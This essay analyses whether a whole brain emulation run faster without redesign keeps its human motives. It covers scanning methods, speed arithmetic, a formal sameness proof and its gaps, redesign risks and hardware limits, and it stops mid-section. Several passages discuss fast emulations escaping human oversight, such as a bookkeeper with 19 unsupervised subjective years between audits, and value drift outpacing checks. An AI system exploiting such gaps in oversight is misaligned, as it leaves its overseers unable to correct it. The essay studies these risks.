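# Running an emulated brain faster without redesigning it, and whether its motives stay human

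## What it means to run an emulated brain faster

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Neuroscientists are interested in the idea because a working model would let them watch thought and memory arise from circuits they can inspect. Writers on the future of machine intelligence are interested because an emulation could give its owners a mind of superhuman speed without their having to design one. It would start with a human being's knowledge, habits and wants, and because it would be software, its owners could run it on faster hardware and have it think at ten or a thousand times the human pace.

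### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap written at Oxford (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), divides brain emulation into three steps. The first is to scan a brain finely enough to see its smallest relevant parts. The second is to interpret the images, turning them into a model that lists each cell, its type and its connections. The third is to simulate the brain by running the model on a computer, along with a simulated body and possibly simulated surroundings.

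Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Lab workers preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick, and image them, typically with an electron microscope (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The resulting wiring diagram leaves out much of how each neuron behaves, so researchers also want recordings of the brain's activity made while it was alive.

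Both works distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. For anyone who cares about motives, this difference is most of emulation's appeal, since a good imitation of a kind person might not be kind in situations the diary did not cover.

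No one knows yet how detailed the copy has to be. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the Oxford roadmap guessed somewhere between a network of individual firing neurons and, two levels further down, a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside compartments of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom grant that emulation is infeasible unless the brain has some level below which the details stop mattering. Their test for having emulated an individual is fairly loose. The model's activity must resemble that person's brain more than any other brain, and most memories and skills must survive, so a copy could pass and still be somewhat colder or more impulsive than the original.

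The work so far concerns much smaller animals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. The research campus HHMI Janelia made the map with Google and other partners. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon produced demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", and found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The map counts the connections between neurons but omits their exact strengths and delays and the electrical properties of the cells.

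A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as that fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the longer report, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and that a human project could cost $10 billion or more and start in about a decade or later.

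### Why the pace is a setting

A living brain runs at the speed of its chemistry. Ions cross membranes and transmitters diffuse at rates that nobody can turn up across the board. A program has no such fixed pace, and the reason is visible in the formal definition that Sandberg and Bostrom give. Write x(t) for the complete state of the brain at step t. A rule f takes that state, together with whatever input I is arriving from outside, and produces the next state. A rule g produces the output O:

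x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model is an emulation if its rule matches f, allowing for a change in how it labels the states. In these equations, t counts steps, and the computer determines how long each step takes. Suppose each step stands for one millisecond of brain activity. A machine that computes a step in a millisecond runs the person at ordinary human speed, and one that takes a microsecond runs the same person a thousand times faster. If the machine halts between two steps, the person is paused and, on resuming, would find only that the clocks outside had jumped. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly count an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original "possibly with a speed difference".

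The speed factor, k, is the number of seconds of brain activity that the emulation completes per second of ordinary time. In the example it is the brain time that a step stands for, divided by the clock time that the computer spends on it. Human speed is k = 1. Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is the amount of brain activity the emulation has gone through, stated as the time a biological brain would need for it, so

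subjective time = k × calendar time.

Despite its name, subjective time doesn't measure how long a period feels, so a dull hour and an absorbing hour both count as one subjective hour.

| Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
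| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

Read the other way, an eighty-year life at k = 1,000 would be over in 29 days.

Guesses about how high k could go usually start by comparing computer parts with neurons. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. Today's brain models come nowhere near those speeds, and fast components do not guarantee a fast emulation. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to k at first, so that doubling the speed takes about twice the hardware, and then more steeply near the limits of the technology.

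### What counts as leaving the brain alone

Redesign means any change to the emulated brain's structure or working rules, such as extra neurons, edited connections or altered chemistry. In the equations, it is a change to f or a change that someone makes to x by hand, so using a faster computer doesn't count as redesign.

Learning doesn't count as redesign either, although it rewires the brain. Living brains constantly strengthen, weaken, grow and prune connections, and Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal emulation to do the same. So "no redesign" means only that engineers don't edit the emulation, which will still change through experience, as people do. At a high k, it can live through a great deal in a short stretch of calendar time.

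Some ways of speeding up an emulated brain would also redesign it. An engineer might save computation by replacing a detailed model of the neuron with a cruder one, or might speed up the electrical signals but leave slower processes, such as hormones, at their old pace. Either would change how the parts act on one another, and so would change f. Keeping the design intact requires a uniform speed-up, in which every modelled process of the brain runs faster by the same factor, along with the body and surroundings that the brain depends on.

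The surroundings matter because of the term I. Two runs at different speeds pass through the same states only if the same inputs arrive at the same steps (and any random noise in the model is also the same). This is easy to arrange in a virtual world that runs at the emulation's pace, but impossible when the emulation is connected to a human colleague. If the colleague spoke at an ordinary 150 words a minute, an emulation running at k = 1,000 would experience a wait of nearly seven minutes for each word, so its life would be very different even though the update rule was unchanged.

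The economist Robin Hanson described a physical version of this in a 1994 essay for the magazine Extropy. He imagined a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain and limbs about 260 times faster than ours. Such people might live among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set about 260 times a day.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways for a mind to be superhuman, and speed is only one of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes all three. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects organised well enough to outperform any existing mind or institution by a wide margin across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks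 that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that no other animal can. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds that it must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

An emulation could lead to any of the three forms of superintelligence. Faster hardware gives speed, and running many copies gives a collective. Quality is harder, since someone would presumably have to understand the brain's design well enough to improve it. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually bring about the others, so a person who was merely fast might work out how to build something cleverer.

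Bostrom's illustrations of speed have become the standard ones. The blogger Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces the passage. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic holds up. Four hours at k = 10,000 is 4.6 subjective years, about the length of a doctorate with sleep included, and eight hours at k = 1,000,000 is 913 years. (Whether a thesis needs anything besides thinking time is another matter.)

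The most vivid example is less accurate. Bostrom describes a mind at k = 10,000 watching a friend's teacup fall to the carpet over several subjective hours. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall from height h, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A one-metre fall therefore takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes, and a fall from chest height, about a metre and a half, takes about an hour and a half. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres, or the observer would have to watch a one-metre fall at about k = 24,000. The error shows that intuition is a poor guide to these speeds, but it doesn't undermine Bostrom's point, since an hour is still plenty of time to order a new cup.

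### Where the idea came from

Hanson's 1994 essay starts from the possibility that people will learn to model small units of the brain long before they understand how the whole brain works. They could then copy a mind the way programmers port software to a new machine, which requires knowing the language the software was written in but not how the software works. The copies, which Hanson called uploads, could run many times faster than ordinary people. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016), emulations, or "ems", run at different speeds, such as the kilo-em at a thousand times human speed and the milli-em at a thousandth, but people still understand brains too poorly to usefully reorganise ems beyond a limited set of tweaks.

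In those works, people speed emulations up without redesigning them because they do not know how to improve them. Hanson was mainly doing economics and did not offer speed as a safety measure. His essay predicts that values would shift over time, as the uploads most willing to copy themselves came to outnumber the rest. Other writers have assumed that emulations would be like us. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, mostly assumes that digital people are just like us, except that others can copy them, run them at different speeds and place them in virtual environments.

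The limitation can be treated as an advantage for safety. On this view, the safest way to make an emulated person more capable is to run the emulation faster without changing anything in it. The person would then think at superhuman speed but keep human motives.

Running an emulated brain faster raises three worries, all of which appear in early form in Hanson's essay. The first is length of life. Hanson thought that uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and at k = 1,000 three hundred subjective years pass in less than four months. The second is isolation, because someone who has to wait minutes for each word an ordinary person speaks may drift away from ordinary people. The third is power. An emulation at k = 1,000 has 2.7 years to think between one morning's news and the next, and Hanson expected such differences to produce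 steep hierarchies in which some uploads might be "gods" compared with others. Someone with that advantage could have exactly the motives they had before the scan and still find many new things worth attempting.

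## The argument that speed leaves motives intact

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk prepared with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulations are a fairly known quantity because they have our values. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of a human mind.) She wanted to run them on faster hardware to gain time for safety work. A project four years ahead of its rivals, running emulations at 1,000 times human speed, would have 4,000 subjective years to take precautions.

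The talk covers this in a few sentences. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes:

1. The emulation starts in the same state as the person's brain and follows the same rule from one moment to the next.
2. What someone wants and is disposed to do at a given moment depends only on that state and that rule.
3. Faster hardware shortens the time that each step takes. It changes neither the state nor the rule.
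4. So, given the same inputs, the emulation has the same motives after the same number of steps, whatever its speed.
5. The person's motives were good enough for others to trust them with the extra ability.
6. So the fast emulation is safe.

Line 4 is a matter of logic and has a short proof. Anyone who thinks emulation is possible has more or less accepted line 2, as long as the state includes the simulated body, because hunger and hormones also motivate people. Lines 1 and 5 are claims about neuroscience and human character, and they are much less certain.

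### Why pace drops out

Write s(n) for the state of the brain and body after n steps, x(n) for the input that arrives at that step, and F for the rule that computes the next state:

s(n+1) = F(s(n), x(n))

This is the Oxford roadmap's definition with different letters (there, x was the state).

Two runs that start in the same state and receive the same input at each step go through the same states, even if one is at k = 1 and the other at k = 1,000. Each computes s(1) by applying F, which does not depend on k, to the same s(0) and x(0), so they agree after one step. If they agree after n steps, each applies F to the same state and input again, so they also agree after n+1. Speed affects only the time at which each step finishes. If a step represents Δ seconds of brain activity, step n finishes nΔ/k seconds after the start.

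If each step simulates one millisecond, a subjective day takes 86.4 million steps. Suppose that in the slow run the emulation decides to forgive its brother at step 50 million, nearly 14 hours after the start. In the fast run it also forgives him at step 50 million, but that step comes 50 seconds after the start.

The same reasoning applies to any inputs, so it bears on motives as well as behaviour. A motive consists partly of what someone would do in situations that never come up. If F and s are the same, the response to every possible insult, bribe or plea is also the same at any speed.

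Some brain models include random noise because real synapses are unreliable. The rule then also uses a random number drawn at each step. As long as the odds don't depend on k, every possible history has the same probability at every speed. If the programmers save the random numbers from one run and reuse them in the other, the two runs match exactly.

This claim is easier to check than most claims about the motives of a powerful mind. People could record everything that reached an emulation during an hour at slow speed, replay it at high speed, and compare the final states. In practice, large parallel computers may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a brain model could amplify those tiny differences. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows the computation somewhat, or compare statistics over many runs instead.

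### What the proof leaves open

The proof compares fast and slow runs of the same program, so it gives no reason to think that the program matches the scanned brain. If F differs slightly from the rule that the living brain followed, the two runs will still match exactly, but both will diverge from the person.

The argument also compares runs after equal numbers of steps, whereas people outside the emulation will compare them on the same calendar date. At one step per millisecond, a calendar year is about 32 billion steps at human speed and 32 trillion at k = 1,000. Experience keeps rewiring the emulation during those steps, so value drift, the gradual change in what a person cares about, can happen even if F works perfectly. An overseer who checks once a calendar year would find the emulation a thousand subjective years older each time. Checking once per subjective year would mean a visit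 every 8 hours and 46 minutes.

Then there are the inputs. Suppose the emulation watches the outside world through a camera, and let w(t) be the picture at clock time t. When the emulation reaches step n, the clock reads nΔ/k, so

x(n) = w(nΔ/k)

and k is back in the equation. Two emulations that start out identical but run at different speeds will receive different inputs almost at once, and from then on the proof doesn't apply to them.

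The proof holds exactly if the owners hold the inputs fixed, for example by giving the emulation a problem and a library, cutting the connection, and collecting the answer at the end. But the emulation then has no contact with anybody else, and the more its life involves slower people, the less of that life the proof covers.

Even if F is right and the inputs are harmless, the same motives can produce different choices. If a person ranks the available options and takes the top one, speed leaves their preferences unchanged but adds options, and one of the new ones may rank highest. For example, a bookkeeper may be honest partly because an auditor comes every Friday. At k = 1,000, the week between audits lasts 19 subjective years. Nobody has observed what the bookkeeper would do with 19 unsupervised years, and the bookkeeper may not know either. Speed brings other kinds of power too, but this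 is enough to cast doubt on line 5, because our evidence of someone's good character comes from a life with ordinary human options.

Suppose someone discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, which most people would call patient, so that $105 next year is worth as much to them as $100 today. At k = 1,000, a calendar month lasts 82 subjective years. If they discount by subjective time, $100 due in a month is worth less than $2 to them now. They would then care very little about what happens in the outside world next month, even though their character hasn't changed. They might correct for this by reasoning in calendar time, as people do when they save for grandchildren, but keeping F the same doesn't guarantee that they will.

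In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulated brains, or ems, have the mental habits of the people they came from but "reject many of the values we hold dear". Hanson's explanation is that attitudes come less from moral progress than people think and more from adapting to new situations. Hanson's ems also compete for work, and employers make more copies of the productive ones, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of speed. But it does show that an em might keep a person's mental habits without keeping their values.

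Salamon had a version of this worry too. Just after saying that emulations have our values, Salamon showed a picture of marching soldiers and commented that this has its downsides. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, goes further. Its summary calls the safety case weak and finds emulations not obviously more trustworthy than AI. That judgement seems too quick for a faithful copy of a well-chosen person, about whom we would know a good deal. It is harder to dismiss for emulations in general, because people differ so much.

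### What redesign changes

A redesigned emulation has all of these gaps and a bigger one, because redesign replaces F with a different rule, F′. Given the same state and input, F and F′ may produce different results at the very first step. An argument from sameness therefore can't show whether the person's motives survive. Someone has to test the new mind or understand brains well enough to predict its motives.

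Salamon said that emulations could in principle enhance themselves by altering their brains, but doubted that this would go well because "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast." The talk gives no experiment or mechanism to support this, though an earlier passage suggests a mechanism. It compares the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that a change in one place has effects throughout. An edit meant to speed up one part of the brain could therefore damage others, perhaps including those involved in weighing other people's pain, and the damage might go unnoticed for a while.

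Redesign also tends to be repeated. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design an even better machine, and Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes that as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation creates the next. If each redesign independently had a 95 per cent chance of preserving what mattered in the original's motives, the chance of preserving it through ten redesigns would be about 60 per cent. Ten moves to faster hardware carry no such risk if they really leave F unchanged.

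Hanson mostly avoids the problem by assuming that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks, but the account of wages in *The Age of Em* assumes a thousand useful tweaks, along with a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs. Hanson's ems are therefore people whom engineers have adjusted in many small ways, not quite the unaltered minds that the speed argument needs.

The ignorance might not last. Neuroscience is slow today partly because living brains are hard to observe and experiments have to run at the brain's own pace. Emulated researchers studying an emulated brain could read any variable they liked, and at k = 1,000 a year-long experiment on a simulated subject would finish overnight. Salamon expected something similar and said that emulation is not a stable state. People with a copyable brain can try variations on it, as evolution did, and spread whatever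 works across all their hardware at once. At first, nobody would know how to do more than change the speed. Once they did, "speed only" would be a rule that somebody had to enforce, probably on the people best placed to break it.

### Why brains are not already faster

Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008) gives a more general reason to be wary of improving on a brain. They ask of every proposed human enhancement why, if the change would be good, we have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that an old trade-off no longer makes sense. Evolution may have lacked a tool or material that engineers have. Or the change may serve something we value that never helped anyone to reproduce. If none of these applies, the likely explanation is that the change has a hidden drawback.

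They had drugs and genes in mind, but the question also applies well to speed. Thinking twice as fast would presumably have helped our ancestors escape predators, so why didn't we evolve to do it?

Energy needs may be one reason our ancestors didn't evolve faster brains. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and 60 per cent in newborns, according to Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). If the brain's energy use rose in proportion to its speed, doubling the speed would raise an adult's food needs by a fifth, which is a lot when food is scarce. An adult would need 2.8 times as much food at ten times the speed, and about 200 times as much at a thousand times the speed. Our ancestors couldn't have eaten that much, whereas the owner of a computer running an emulation can buy more electricity.

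Signalling is another. Nerve fibres carry pulses at no more than about 120 metres per second, and faster fibres have to be thicker. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen points out that white matter, the insulated long-distance wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. We already devote that much tissue to fast signalling, and the birth canal limits the size of the skull. Benson-Tilsen lists metal, wires and nearly unlimited power among the resources that evolution didn't have.

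Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a change would improve us, evolution has not already made it. For faster brains, there are two good answers. A faster brain would need more energy, but food is no longer scarce in the way that once made this a disadvantage. Evolution also had no copper wire, which carries signals much faster than nerve fibers do.

The case against this argument is that evolution may have tuned our pace to suit how we live, so the speed of our cells may not be the only reason for it. The body can release adrenaline within seconds, so slow chemistry doesn't force a grudge to last a week. Perhaps it lasts a week because that is about how long it takes to find out whether the other person is sorry. Perhaps people wait for each other in conversation, sleep on decisions and take months to grieve because that timing suits a body that has to eat and walk, and a group whose members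 do everything at the same rate.

This is speculative, but the heuristic is meant to make us take such possibilities seriously. For example, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about stimulants that keep people awake, despite their appeal, because sleep has important functions that scientists poorly understand.

A uniform speed-up answers half of the objection. The simulated body, meals and nights all run faster together, so anything tuned to the body stays in tune, as does anything tuned to companions running at the same speed. But the emulation falls out of step with everyone at k = 1. At k = 1,000, a week-long grudge lasts about ten minutes by outside clocks, and ten seconds of rage lasts a hundredth of a second, which is too short for a friend outside to say "calm down".

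Passing this test is weaker evidence about motives than it seems. Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as any improvement of function beyond the normal healthy range, and add that it need not be desirable for the individual or for society. A fast mind could therefore work very well and still be dangerous. The test also doesn't clearly favour speed over redesign. Bostrom and colleagues give a green light to interventions that would moderately increase brain growth before birth, because food is now plentiful and caesarean sections are available. By the same reasoning, an emulation could have extra neurons, since it has no skull to limit its size. The advantage of speed has to come from the proof that F stays the same, so it depends on F being right to begin with.

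### When the copy is slightly wrong

Nobody can yet specify the right F for a human brain, and scientists know least about its slow processes. Benson-Tilsen's overview groups the processes in a neuron by how long they take. Researchers partly understand those that take less than a second, such as electrical firing, but know little about those that take more than about five seconds, such as changes in which genes are active and in the cell's shape and wiring. An emulation without these slower processes could finish a sentence, but it couldn't learn anything from having said it.

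*Against Whole Brain Emulation* objects to Hanson's comparison of emulation with porting software. In ordinary porting, most of the complexity is in the program being moved, and little is in the emulator that runs it. This may well not hold for a brain, because the scan supplies only the program, and the emulator has to contain working models of living cells, which are themselves complicated machines. An error in one of these models is an error in F and affects every cell of that type.

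Researchers could fill the gaps in roughly two ways. They could study the biology of each cell type, or they could measure what they can and use machine learning to find settings that make the whole emulation work. Zanichelli and colleagues favour a mixture for large brains, where researchers can't record every neuron. They would train models on worms and young zebrafish, in which they can measure both structure and activity, and then use the models to infer how a neuron behaves from how it looks. There is some evidence that this can work, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Stanford has announced a more purely data-driven project, which aims to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about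 the project's feasibility and usefulness.

Benson-Tilsen criticized the machine-learning route in a later essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026). Training produces a system that does the job, but not necessarily in the way the human brain does it, since most ways of doing the job are not human ones. The resulting mind might be just like a person on the scale of 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, as learning rules that no human ever had alter its human memories. Benson-Tilsen argues that each gap engineers fill this way weakens the safety case, because the whole reason for trusting an emulation was that it came from a human.

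Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would probably be worth its risks, but worries that partial successes will come first and that AI developers will use them to build something powerful and inhuman. Money is available for such work. The start-up Flourish, where one neuroscientist speaks of discovering the brain's "core algorithm", reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026).

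Errors in an emulation may fall most heavily on its motives. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces drives and feelings, took part in the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay. Byrnes thinks that the cortex runs roughly one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, while innate drives such as loneliness and compassion depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons deeper in the brain, each with its own function. Byrnes estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, three thousand would take three centuries. Byrnes wants wiring maps to speed this up, and they might. But if this picture is even roughly right, ability is easier to reproduce than motive because it depends on a more uniform part of the brain, and a project under pressure to show results would get ability working first. The emulation could then pass every test of memory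 and reasoning before the mechanisms behind its compassion were complete.

The wish for speed adds to the pressure on engineers to leave out detail. The cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to k, so on a fixed budget, each second of brain activity at k = 1,000 has to cost a thousandth as much to compute as at k = 1. Slow chemistry that doesn't affect same-day test results would be an obvious candidate for removal.

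If F contains an error that takes a subjective time T to produce a noticeable change of character, the change appears after T/k in calendar time.

| Subjective time until the error shows | Calendar time at k = 10 | at k = 1,000 | at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 0.00003 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds | 0.0006 seconds |
| 1 day | 2.4 hours | 86 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
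| 1 year | 37 days | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
| 30 years | 3 years | 11 days | 16 minutes |

The top rows are less worrying, since anyone would notice an emulation that went strange within a subjective day and would switch it off. The bottom row is worse because an emulation that stays true to its original for thirty subjective years would pass almost any test people could think of, yet at k = 1,000 it would begin to go wrong after about eleven days. To keep it faithful for one calendar year at that speed, the engineers would need a T of at least a thousand years.

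How hard it is to keep a copy faithful depends on how small errors grow over time. If they add up steadily, a copy that is a thousand times more accurate stays faithful a thousand times longer, so better neuroscience helps a great deal. If they compound, it helps very little. For example, if an error starts at a millionth of the size that would matter and doubles every subjective year, it reaches that size in about 20 subjective years, which is about a week of real time at a speedup of k = 1,000. Making the copy a thousand times more accurate extends this to about 30 subjective years, or 11 days of real time, a gain of less than four days.

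An emulation's errors may die out, since real brains tolerate a good deal of disturbance. People lose neurons, get drunk or run fevers, and are recognisably themselves a week later. An emulation only has to remain someone the original could plausibly have become, not go through exactly the same states. But some of the processes that bring a brain back to normal, such as the gradual readjustment of synapses after unusual activity, take hours or days. They are part of the slow chemistry that is hardest to model, so an emulation might have small errors and also lack the processes that would have corrected them.

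One of Benson-Tilsen's critics in the same discussion thought that testing could handle most of this. A sensible project would begin with flies and mice, and ordinary scientists could give an emulated mouse a battery of tests to see whether it behaved like a mouse. Speed helps, since at k = 1,000 a mouse's two-year life takes under eighteen hours, and slow faults that would take decades to appear at human pace would turn up within days. The laboratory can compare an emulated mouse with real ones, which are plentiful and short-lived. Results from a human emulation are harder to check, because it can live through twenty years in a week, while researchers would need twenty years to see how that much time normally changes a living person.

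## Whether a brain can be sped up evenly

The proof that pace makes no difference requires a uniform speed-up, which is easier to arrange in a program than it sounds. If the brain, body and surroundings are all variables in one simulation, a faster machine speeds them up together. Engineers can update slow variables such as hormone levels less often, perhaps once per simulated minute, as long as they measure that minute in simulation steps. The speed-up is uniform if nothing that affects the brain is timed by the outside clock.

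An emulated brain speeds up evenly only if everything it interacts with speeds up by the same factor, k. A physical robot arm breaks this rule, as does a schedule of hormone levels copied from a living body, because both still run in real time. A shortage of computing power usually doesn't break it. In many large simulators, every processor waits for the slowest one before starting the next step, so an overloaded part lowers k equally for the whole brain.

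### What has to keep in step

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the brain's time scales span at least twelve orders of magnitude, from electrical activity in milliseconds to physical change over decades. The durations below are approximate. The last column shows how long each process would seem to take if it stayed at its old pace while everything else ran at k = 1,000.

| Process | Usual duration | Clock time at k = 1,000 | Subjective duration if left behind |
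|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve impulse | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| A signal crossing the brain | 10 milliseconds | 10 microseconds | 10 seconds |
| The stress hormone cortisol falling by half | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 42 days |
| A strengthened synapse becoming stable | 3 hours | 11 seconds | 4 months |
| One cycle of waking and sleep | 24 hours | 86 seconds | 2.7 years |

Take cortisol. The brain triggers its release from the adrenal glands, and the liver does most of the work of clearing it from the blood. Suppose an engineer speeds up the brain and the glands but forgets the liver. The glands release p units per subjective hour, and the liver removes the hormone at a rate λ per clock hour. In subjective time τ, the level C then changes at the rate

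dC/dτ = p − (λ/k)C

and settles where release and removal balance, at

C = kp/λ

The cortisol level would be normal at k = 1, ten times normal at k = 10, and a thousand times normal at k = 1,000. A real brain cuts release when the level gets too high, so the rise would be smaller than that. But cutting release doesn't remove the hormone already in the blood. After one bad fright at k = 1,000, the level would take 42 subjective days to fall by half and about five and a half months to fall to a sixteenth. People with Cushing's syndrome, whose bodies have too much cortisol for long periods, often become depressed, irritable and forgetful. Even with the right neurons and memories, the emulation might have a different temperament by the end of its first afternoon.

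Hanson recognized this danger in the Extropy essay, where he predicted that uploads with faulty hormonal regulation of emotions would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Other mismatches would only produce absurd results. For example, if the need for sleep followed the outside clock, an emulation at k = 1,000 would stay awake for 22 subjective months and then sleep for 11.

Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments on both sides of the dispute over how much of the body to simulate. Hormones and metabolites constantly act on the brain, so an emulation may need a close copy of the person's own body to keep their temperament and drives. But people remain themselves after losing limbs and organs, which suggests that a rough body with working senses would do. The second argument seems good enough for identity but weak for motives, since someone on a high dose of steroids is still the same person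 but may behave in ways that frighten their family.

### How fast the hardware could go

Hanson works out a ceiling for k in *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, from two comparisons between neurons and electronics.

One concerns the speed of signals. Human nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. The ratio is 300 million for the slowest fibres and 1.25 million for the fastest. An even speed-up has to deliver every signal on time, so the lower figure is the one that counts. (The fastest fibres belong to motor neurons in the spinal cord, according to Discover, so the brain alone might allow a little more.)

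This assumes a computer the size of a brain. A smaller one could go faster, as Hanson notes, and by the same reasoning a larger one has to go slower. In a machine 50 metres across, with its parts arranged like those of a brain 15 centimetres across, signals would have 333 times as far to travel, which would lower the maximum speedup from 1.25 million to about 3,750.

The other comparison concerns the time it takes to decide whether a neuron fires. Real neurons usually need at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest circuits Hanson knew of switched in 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. A program would need many such cycles to work out one firing, and nobody knows how many. Hanson supposes 10,000, enough for quite a complex program whose parts run in parallel. Then

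time per firing = 10,000 × 1.5 trillionths of a second = 15 nanoseconds

k = 20 milliseconds ÷ 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million

which Hanson rounds to a million.

Ordinary hardware falls far short of these assumptions. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard model of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons, at a record 22.7 times real time. Their processors completed 1.85 billion cycles per second, and each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds took about 8,100 cycles. At that rate, Hanson's 20 milliseconds would take 1.6 million cycles, about 160 times the allowance, and each cycle lasted about 360 times as long as a switch in Hanson's fastest circuit. Multiplied together, those two factors account for the whole gap between a speedup of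 22.7 and one of 1.3 million. Better programs might shrink the first factor, but the second is harder to reduce, since the clock speeds of commercial chips have risen little in twenty years, largely because faster chips get too hot.

Below the ceiling, speed is cheap in one sense. Neurons work in parallel, so engineers can spread them over more processors. The extra cost is in computing power. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, a faster emulation needs about the same memory, because there is still only one brain to store. If running at human speed costs c per hour, running at k costs ck per hour. A task of T subjective hours takes T/k clock hours, so its total cost is

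ck × T/k = cT

and k cancels. An hour of thought costs the same at any speed and arrives sooner at a high one. *The Age of Em* expects this to hold up to at least a million times human speed. Hanson calls the highest speed at which it still holds the "top cheap" speed.

On today's machines, adding processors stops helping much earlier. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled their hardware from four processors to eight, the model's speed fell from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 times at best. Each processor had less to compute, but coordinating them took longer.

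Energy use lowers the maximum speed further. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 nanojoules for each signal delivered across a synapse. *NeuroRing* (2026) reports 783 nanojoules for an earlier cluster of 432 reprogrammable chips, so efficiency has improved a lot. A human brain has at least 100 trillion connections. If each carried signals at the model's average rate of 3.2 per second, a whole brain at k = 1 would draw about 4 megawatts. At k = 1,000 it would draw 4 gigawatts, the output of about four large nuclear reactors, and at k = 1,000,000 it would draw more electricity than the world now uses. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $420 per subjective hour at each of these speeds, but fitting a thousand subjective hours into one real hour would still require the output of about four reactors.

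A living brain uses about 20 watts. Equally efficient hardware would need 20 kilowatts at k = 1,000 and 20 megawatts at k = 1,000,000. A rich owner could afford that much power, but removing 20 megawatts of heat from something the size of a head would be difficult. A larger computer would be easier to cool, but signals would take longer to cross it. Hanson imagines cities in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume, and even there the typical em runs at only a thousand times human speed. Those ems use reversible hardware, which wastes very little energy per operation when it runs slowly but more as it speeds up, so the same thought takes more energy at a higher speed.

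### How fast brain models run today

Researchers usually report a real-time factor, which *Constructive community race* (2025) defines as clock time divided by model time. It is the reciprocal of k. Converted to k, the main results are:
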